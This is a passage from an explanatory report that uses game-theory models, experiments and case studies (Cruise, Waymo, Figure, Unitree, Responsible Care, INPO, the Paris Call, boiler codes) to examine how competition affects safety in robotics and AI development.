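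Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety further when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

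*s* = *μ* / *en*

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity reduce *s*. A larger *μ* raises *s*, because differences in skill then matter more than any advantage from skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

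| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak takes more risks, because it can win only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With *e* at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level its closest rival would overtake it by cutting precautions.

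Having no information is always safest in this model, but public information is sometimes safer than private information. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each team knows every team's capability. Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, a weak and reckless team is less likely to win in a larger field.

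The result gives robot makers a reason to be careful about sharing how advanced their products are, but it does not show that they should hide test results or accident records. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so none can respond later to another team's choice.

### When rivals can respond to each other

A second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), lets two firms respond by choosing at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the leader moves further past the threshold.

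A firm's profits rise at a rate *α* as its own capability grows and fall at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's does. If both firms race at full speed instead of keeping pace with the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The outcome depends on how this compares with the rate of disaster. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one-half, there are three ranges:

- Below 0.5 disasters per unit of time, the firms race. The extra profit outweighs the danger, and both firms earn more than they would by keeping pace with safety.
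- Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can last. Both firms would be better off with restraint, but if one is sure to race, the other's best reply is to race too.
- Above 1, which is (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm with a small lead gains by holding back at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the lead it gives up.

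Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. But even when risk is high, the leader prefers to keep racing if safety has already fallen far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

The low-risk range needs a different remedy from the middle range. Firms in the middle range would welcome an agreement to slow down, but firms in the low range would not, because both prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, so a race in the low range could still be very harmful to everyone else.

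Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's rival can see its new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. If *g* is one-half and the delay is a year, the lead equals six months of progress at full speed. At low risk, restraint fails however short the delay is, and at high risk it can survive any delay. In the range between, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems could shorten it.

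Slow detection has a similar effect in the two-maker game. If a maker can launch two hastily tested robots before its rival finds out, the chance of a further launch must be at least 63%, instead of 40%, for thorough testing to be worthwhile.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals' progress increases the danger. But the teams in their model choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, they can use the same knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up, and the threat of punishment can keep both slow.

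*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, if they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

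The type of rule also matters. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan assumed several of the inputs and took others from a published scenario, so the percentages are not forecasts. The comparison is still useful for robots because a compulsory six-month test can reveal faults and also delays every maker equally, so nobody gains a lead by skipping it.

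### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and also earned the player more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

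The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a player who always chose Unsafe had a 60% chance of losing everything after a win.

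Suppose each player had to choose Safe or Unsafe for an entire race of nine rounds, the expected length. With a maximum risk of 60%, two safe players expect 59 points each and two unsafe players expect 27 each. If one chooses Safe and the other Unsafe, the safe player expects 5 points and the unsafe player 49. This is a stag hunt, in which a player should choose Safe if the chance that the other will do so is above 68%. With a maximum risk of 90%, that threshold falls to 3%.

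On this calculation, people should have played much more safely at 90% than at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted this difference before collecting the data, but did not find it. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant effect.

In the 10% version, which was added later, two players who always choose Unsafe expect slightly more than two who always choose Safe (61 points versus 59), so both have reason to race. The test statistics and regression estimates suggest that people chose Unsafe somewhat more often in this version, although one figure caption in the paper states the opposite.

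After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. In the regression the researchers had specified in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

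The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. Without that control, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. These analyses explain little of the variation between decisions and do not prove that one move caused the next.

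The experiment also left out much of what matters in a real race. The risk fell only on the player who took it, and the same people did not have to face each other again in the next market. The results offer some support for the idea that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to another, but little evidence of how often managers would make them when they have engineers and lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect.

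In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that the share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano.

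A model may not understand the race it is playing. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%. Rewording the game also changed its choices. The study is exploratory and better evidence about the tested models than about companies.

### The case that competition makes robots safer

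Competition can also make robots safer. If customers want safe robots and can recognise them, a careless maker loses sales to a careful one. Suppose warehouses let only tested robots work outside fences, so that the only maker that tests earns 8 and its rival earns 1. If both test, they still earn 6 each, and if neither does, they earn 3 each. Each maker then earns more by testing, whatever the other does. A company with no rivals might be content to keep selling fenced robots.

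*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of several firms that buy access to the same AI model. Accidents raise a firm's costs, so a firm that prevents them can take sales from its rivals. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than it would if the firms coordinated to maximise their total profit.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect could be. If the firms' products are fairly close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the cost of accidents halves whenever safety training doubles, two competing firms each do 29% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. With five firms, the excess is 91%. However, each of the five does 20% less safety training than each of the two, because stronger competition leaves them less profit to protect.

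Launching robots sooner can also save lives. Suppose Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes is right and each robotaxi replaces a human driver. For every 100 serious-injury crashes human drivers would have in a year, robotaxis would have five. If another year of testing could reduce the five to four, it would allow 95 more crashes during the delay and prevent one each year after launch, so it would take 95 years to make up for the delay.

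Rivals can also help customers by exposing one another's weaknesses, and a fault is less likely to affect every robot if the industry uses many designs. Agreements to slow down are risky too, because companies could use them to keep prices high or newcomers out. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective-action problem, since the companies would all earn more if they stopped, but it benefits their customers. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of proposals to slow AI development warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

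This argument is strong where buyers can judge safety and bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy's result depends on buyers bearing that cost, because a firm in the model invests only to reduce its own costs. Firms can also invest more than the industry would like and still invest too little for everybody else. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and, in its main version, counts harm to consumers only when it costs the firms money.

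The supplier of the shared AI model may invest too little in safety, even when its customers compete hard on it. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The supplier of a toolkit that many robot makers use to detect people could underinvest for the same reason.

### How well the argument fits robots

Robots are in some ways an easier case than general AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a robot arm crushes a worker's hand, people usually know when and where it happened and can read the maker's name on the machine. The company responsible is therefore more likely to bear the cost, although a shared component or a second robot can make the cause less clear.

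The prize for being first is also smaller than in a race to build a uniquely powerful AI. Hundreds of companies make service robots, and a warehouse that buys one brand this year can buy another later. But early entry has advantages. Askell and colleagues mention patents, customers who find it costly to switch, and access to scarce resources such as data and skilled staff. A robot maker with machines in service can train its controllers on their recordings, and a customer that has connected its warehouse software to one fleet may hesitate to repeat that work for another.

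Later entrants can copy what worked, learn from the leader's accidents and wait until the rules are clearer. Some of the research that Askell and colleagues cite finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, the pressure to launch early is weaker than investors' enthusiasm for first movers suggests.

Even a strong late-mover advantage may not stop every early launch. Suppose that in the original game, a maker that tests while its rival launches early earns 4 instead of 1, because the rival has paid to develop the market. A maker now does better by testing if the other launches early (4 instead of 3), but still does better by launching early if the other tests (8 instead of 6). One is therefore likely to launch early while the other tests. Trust can then encourage an early launch, because the surer a maker is that its rival will test, the more it expects to gain by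 launching early.

Robot makers probably have less reason for mutual restraint than the firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe. A serious injury can bankrupt a small company and may harm its rivals' reputations, but it rarely ends the whole industry's profits. Makers may therefore be in the low-risk range, where they all prefer to race. In the two-maker game, both would then earn 7 by launching early and only 6 by testing. No maker would want an agreement to slow down, though the people the robots could injure might.

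Many of those people are bystanders, not customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' owners. A buyer who cares only about its own losses will not pay extra to protect bystanders, so protecting them does not help a maker win that buyer's business.

Even a careful buyer may be unable to tell which robot is safer. A warehouse with 20 humanoids that each work 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would log 96,000 robot-hours a year. Suppose one brand seriously injures someone once in a million hours on average, and another once in 200,000. The warehouse would have about a 91% chance of a year without a serious injury with the safer brand, and a 62% chance with the other. Most buyers of the second brand would therefore see no serious injuries in the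 first year, even though its robots are five times as dangerous.

Better information would give the careful maker an advantage. If each serious injury cost the warehouse $500,000, the safer brand would save it about $192,000 a year, or $9,600 per robot, which is roughly 9% of the rent Agility plans to charge. If the warehouse paid only a fifth of the cost and injured people bore the rest, the saving would shrink to about $1,900 per robot, and a slightly cheaper or faster rival could easily win the order.

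The pressure therefore differs between kinds of robot. The buyer of a factory arm usually employs the people at risk and can test the arm, so its maker gains more by making it safe. A family with a home humanoid has only one robot from which to judge its safety. Delivery robots and driverless taxis mostly endanger people who neither buy nor sell them, although their operators keep control of the fleet and can count accidents over millions of miles.

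Rivals can learn more than most buyers about what a maker has done to make its robot safe. They can buy the robot, take it apart and measure how it stops, which AI companies cannot do with a competitor's unreleased model. But rivals cannot see which tests the maker skipped, and a software update can quickly make their measurements out of date.

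## Accidents, shared reputation and voluntary commitments

In the two-maker game, a company tests its robot before launch if it would lose enough by launching early. Driverless taxis are a real case to compare with that prediction. In 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, were competing for passengers in San Francisco when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the street.

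### What Cruise's car did and what the company disclosed

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the accident in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

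Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But with a person underneath it, the car should have stayed where it was. Moving again was therefore Cruise's failure, even though another driver caused the first impact.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash by video call to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but that part failed to play. In the afternoon the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for details of what happened after the crash. NHTSA received the full video the same day. Cruise never corrected the report, and a further report ten days after the accident did not mention the dragging either.

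California's motor vehicle department withdrew Cruise's permit, saying among other reasons that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then paused operations everywhere. NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if, for three years, the company cooperated with investigators, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

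These fines total $2 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit did far more damage. By January 2024 the collision had "derailed" General Motors' plans for self-driving cars, as Liedtke (2024) put it, and that December the company stopped funding the robotaxi business. California could impose this penalty only because a driverless taxi needs a state permit to operate. A company that sells a humanoid robot to a warehouse usually doesn't need one.

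The case is probably better evidence about the consequences of hiding an accident than about the consequences of having one. If Cruise had described the dragging in its first report, California might still have suspended the permit, but the company would have had a better chance of getting it back and would not have been charged with filing a false report.

Waymo, Cruise's main rival, does not seem to have suffered much from the Cruise collision. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In February 2024, after local officials objected, California's utilities commission suspended Waymo's request to expand its service, but it approved the request on 1 March. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, 68% of US drivers said they were afraid of fully self-driving cars in early 2023, and 66% said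 so in early 2024. The share had already risen from 55% in 2022, before the Cruise collision, so the collision did not cause the rise.

After the accident, Waymo lost its largest American competitor and kept its own permit, which is evidence against the idea that one bad accident always harms a whole industry. It doesn't prove that Waymo gained from the accident, since the company might have grown even faster without the collision.

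### Whether caution has paid for Waymo

Waymo publishes its crash record and updates it regularly. The 95% reduction mentioned earlier covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance. Together, the two figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo, two of them in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

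Three is a small number, so the true rate is uncertain. If the human figure is exact, the data are compatible with a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very good result.

Waymo had 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, and in many of the 88 another driver presumably ran into a Waymo from behind. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are thus of a kind it can do comparatively little about.

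Comparing robots with people is difficult, and some of the choices matter:

- Police never hear about many minor human crashes. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for this, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported, which may be wrong for a particular city. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything makes its own record look worse.
- The human figure comes from the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most, and excludes motorways.
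- The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its behaviour contributed to them.

Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. There is also too little data yet to conclude much about deaths. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the comparison. Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

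Waymo's data are still much better than anything available for humanoids. Companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo lists the report numbers, so outside researchers can check its count. They have no comparable way to check a humanoid maker's claim that its robots have worked for thousands of hours without hurting anyone.

It is less clear whether caution has paid off financially. In June 2026 Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so customers evidently want the service. But Google began the project in 2009, and Alphabet has covered its losses ever since. The part of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost more than $4 billion in 2024. Waymo's record shows that a careful company can outlast a hastier one if its owner is rich and patient. A start-up with a year's cash could be just as careful and go bankrupt before its safety record was long enough to be convincing.

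### Two disputes over humanoids

No humanoid accident has yet had consequences like those of the Cruise collision. However, a lawsuit against Figure, the Californian humanoid maker, concerns the kind of pressure to launch early that the game describes. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. In the next two paragraphs, all claims about Figure's conduct are his allegations.

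Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he warned the chief executive and chief engineer in September 2025 that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company fired him days later. According to Robotics and Automation News, the complaint cites internal impact tests in which the Figure 02 produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, and describes a malfunction in which a robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that Figure allegedly dropped a plan to certify the robot's emergency stop.

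The allegation about investors matters most for competition. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reports Gruendel's claim that he presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, that the plan helped to secure their money, and that the company "gutted" it in the same month that the funding round closed.

Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would refute his claims in court. When this was reported in November 2025, no court had tested either side's account. A high impact force in a test would not by itself make a robot unsafe to sell. A maker could limit the force in normal use, and most industrial arms can also break bones.

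If the account of the funding round were true, it would show a weakness in relying on investors to demand safety. Investors can read a company's safety plan before they invest, but afterwards they depend on the company to tell them whether it has kept to the plan. An employee may be the only person able to warn them if it has not.

The accident at a public show in China is easier to verify because somebody filmed it. On 1 June 2026, a Unitree G1 performing a programmed kung-fu routine at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports the organisers' statement that the boy had no serious injuries and did not need hospital treatment. In March, another humanoid had struck a child in the face during a dance show, also without serious injury.

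The robot in Urumqi apparently carried on with its routine when the boy came within reach. Detecting him might not have prevented the kick. In the Siemens tests described earlier, a G1 needed 0.5 to 1.3 seconds to come to a balanced standstill, and a kick can be over sooner. A rope to keep the audience a few metres back would have been cheaper and more reliable than detection, and putting one up was the organisers' job. The maker could have helped by locking fast routines until an operator confirmed that the area was clear.

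The video spread widely, and Kowal argued that someone should force makers to add safeguards. Unitree's shares still soared when they began trading eleven weeks later. The injury healed quickly and happened at a show that someone else organised, and it seems to have done Unitree almost no harm.

### Why one maker's accident can cost the others

After an accident, outsiders learn something about both the company involved and its type of machine. Blame spreads to other companies more easily when outsiders can't tell them apart. San Francisco's passengers could see the company's name on each robotaxi, and regulators had separate crash reports for each company. Someone who watches a ten-second clip of a humanoid kicking a child has much less information about which company made it.

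Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett, who study how industries regulate themselves, call this shared reputation a "reputation commons". Like fishermen who share a lake, companies can each use up some of it while their rivals bear most of the loss. But a fisherman who overfishes at least catches more fish, while a company can damage the industry's reputation without gaining any customers.

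Suppose an industry has ten humanoid makers. An accident costs the maker responsible 40 and each of the other nine makers 10, because customers become wary of all humanoids. Spending 8 on better testing would cut one maker's chance of an accident by ten percentage points. That would save it only 4, so it has no reason to spend the money. But it would also save the other makers 1 each, or 9 altogether, so the industry would save 13 by spending 8.

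The other nine makers therefore have a motive to police the careless one. They could pay it the missing 4, about 0.44 each, and still gain. They could also threaten it with losing something worth more than 4, such as membership of an association that customers trust. However, no rival would do this alone, because it would spend 4 to save itself 1. The nine have to share the cost, and each would like the other eight to pay. Policing the industry is thus also a collective-action problem, though a smaller one than the original.

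The motive disappears if rivals gain more from an accident than they lose. If each of the nine lost 10 in trust but gained 12 in orders from the customers of the company that had the accident, each would be better off by 2. Something like this may have happened between Waymo and Cruise. Companies have most reason to police one another when customers cannot tell them apart, or when a bad accident could lead to new rules for all of them.

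### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies were in that position in the 1980s. In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the public was angry at the whole industry, and companies expected stricter laws. In 1985, Canada's chemical association launched a programme called Responsible Care. The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

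In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members then behaved better, using the official inventory of toxic releases to compare members' plants with those of non-members between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than usual for their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

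King and Lenox attribute this to the programme's lack of explicit sanctions. Members assessed their own progress, and a company that fell behind could keep the badge. Such a scheme attracts companies with something to hide, because companies with poor reputations gain the most from a badge. Once they join, careful members share the badge with them and have less reason to make further efforts.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. Before Responsible Care, an accident tended to lower the other companies' share prices. This effect became smaller after the programme began.

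Together, the two studies suggest that the programme may have protected members from the consequences of one another's accidents without making those members any cleaner. In the ten-maker example, if a badge reassured customers and cut the loss to each rival from 10 to 2, the nine rivals' total saving from policing the tenth would fall from 9 to 1.8. That is less than the extra 4 the careless maker needs to make testing worthwhile, so the others would no longer pay it. A programme that restores trust too easily can therefore remove its members' reason for creating it.

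King and Lenox measured pollution, but a study of accidents reached a more favourable result. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined US chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that taking part in Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly 70%. If that estimate is right, investors had good reason to worry less. A companion study by the same researchers found that the programme's members polluted more than comparable plants, which agrees with King and Lenox.

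The difference could arise because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. A voluntary programme may therefore help companies do what already benefits them, by spreading knowledge of good methods, and fail where the benefit goes to others. The estimate also depends on how well the researchers allowed for differences between companies that chose to join and those that did not, which is always difficult. The American association later made outside certification of members' management systems compulsory, so it evidently thought self-assessment was not enough.

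This would suggest that a voluntary programme for robots might well reduce accidents that halt a customer's warehouse, but would probably do less to protect pedestrians.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies set up a stricter scheme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

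*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute worked. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends weeks at each plant watching people work, then grades it. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

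Embarrassment did not always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute criticised the management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping in the control room. The institute's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees's account suggests the institute's criticism was much more effective once the regulator had shown it would act.

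| | Responsible Care in its first decade | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Visiting teams grade each plant |
| Cost of a poor result | No explicit penalty | Exposure to other chief executives, dearer insurance |
| Regulator | Played no part in the programme | Can shut the plant |
| Members' markets | Many sold to the same customers | Mostly separate territories |

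American reactors have become much more reliable since then. They ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and have run at around 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because the regulator tightened its rules after the accident, and companies gained experience and later had stronger commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. The scheme has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a centimetre of steel to hold in the coolant. Neither the institute nor the regulator had caught the damage in time.

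Robot makers would find this scheme difficult to copy. For most of the institute's early history, its members were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a company lost nothing by lending an engineer to another plant or describing its own mistakes. Agility would be reluctant to let engineers from Figure, a competitor, spend two weeks in its laboratory. The nuclear industry also had only a few dozen companies, while hundreds of companies make robots, and few would expect an accident at another company to put them out of business. A robot scheme would probably need inspectors who did not work for a competitor, and a customer, insurer or regulator that could make a bad grade expensive.

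### The pledge not to arm general-purpose robots

Robot makers have already made one prominent collective promise, though it concerns deliberate harm rather than accidents. In October 2022, six companies signed an open letter promising not to arm their robots. The signatories were Boston Dynamics (which makes the robot dog Spot), Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree.

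The companies gave shared reputation as one reason for their pledge, warning in the letter that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology and so put its benefits at risk. They promised not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that controls them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

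The letter set up no inspections, complaints procedure or penalty. In the two-maker game, such a promise can hold only if the companies lose little by keeping it. Most of the signatories probably did lose little, since they sold robots for inspecting factories, moving goods and research. Ghost Robotics did not sign. It had the most to lose from the promise, since it supplies robot dogs to the armed forces and its robot had appeared with a rifle at a trade show in 2021.

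Later events show how hard it is to tell whether a signatory has kept its commitment. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle during a military exercise with Cambodia, and several news outlets identified it as a Unitree. Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. The identification and the company's statement could both be true, because Unitree sells its robots widely and a buyer can resell one or mount a gun on it. An American company has also sold a robot dog with a flamethrower that appeared to use a Unitree body.

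None of this proves that Unitree broke the pledge, which covers what the company does and what it helps others to do. But outsiders cannot check how carefully Unitree reviewed its customers, and the other five signatories have no agreed way to ask. If pictures of armed robot dogs reduce public trust, all six companies lose it, including those that turned such customers away.

A stricter promise could be specific enough to check. The makers could keep records of who bought each robot, refuse software updates to robots that customers had armed, and let an outside body inspect the records. These measures would cost them money and some sales, and companies usually need assurance that their competitors will do the same before they accept such losses.

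### The Paris Call

In November 2026 AI companies and governments made a broader promise at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the resulting declaration on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The robot examples point to much the same conclusion.

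Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

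Some of the commitments are concrete. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promise secure channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. Such a channel would matter in a case like Gruendel's, where the person who claims to know about a danger has also lost his job.

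Other passages give the companies considerable discretion. The companies will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that its present arrangements are enough. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines, names no body to check compliance and specifies no penalty for breaking a promise.

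The strongest sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This adds little in countries where the standards are already binding or where there are none. It could make a difference where a government has recognised a voluntary standard, if signatories then treated that standard as binding.

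*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The article also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. These absences may matter as much as the lack of penalties, because a company that slowed down to meet its commitments would still be competing with Google, and a promise by some competitors does little to change what the others expect to gain.

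Even so, the declaration could be useful where companies would hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same. If companies published their test results in a common format, each could see whether the others were testing, which is the information players in a stag hunt lack. For this to work, the results would have to be published before the next model was released, and someone other than the developer would have to confirm them. The declaration promises a public repository but sets no date for it.

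The Paris Call affects robots only indirectly, because no major robot maker signed it and its text does not cover physical machines. It could affect robots through suppliers, if a signatory's model controlled a robot. But Boston Dynamics has chosen Google DeepMind as its AI partner, and Google did not sign.

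## The technical standards that exist and those still missing

A promise to test robots responsibly is hard to check unless it specifies the tests and what counts as a pass. A technical standard can specify both. For a humanoid, it might set how many times the robot must stop on a wet floor without falling, and how the laboratory should wet the floor. American boiler makers agreed on similar details more than a century ago, after explosions had killed thousands of people.

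### How steam boilers got a common code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The likely cause was a crack inside an overlapping riveted seam, where an inspector could not see it.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and set up a board to write the rules. The board's members came from the businesses that made, used and insured boilers, and from the engineers who ran them. Other states and cities wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one place could be illegal in another. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a single code that every state could adopt. ASME published the first edition in 1915.

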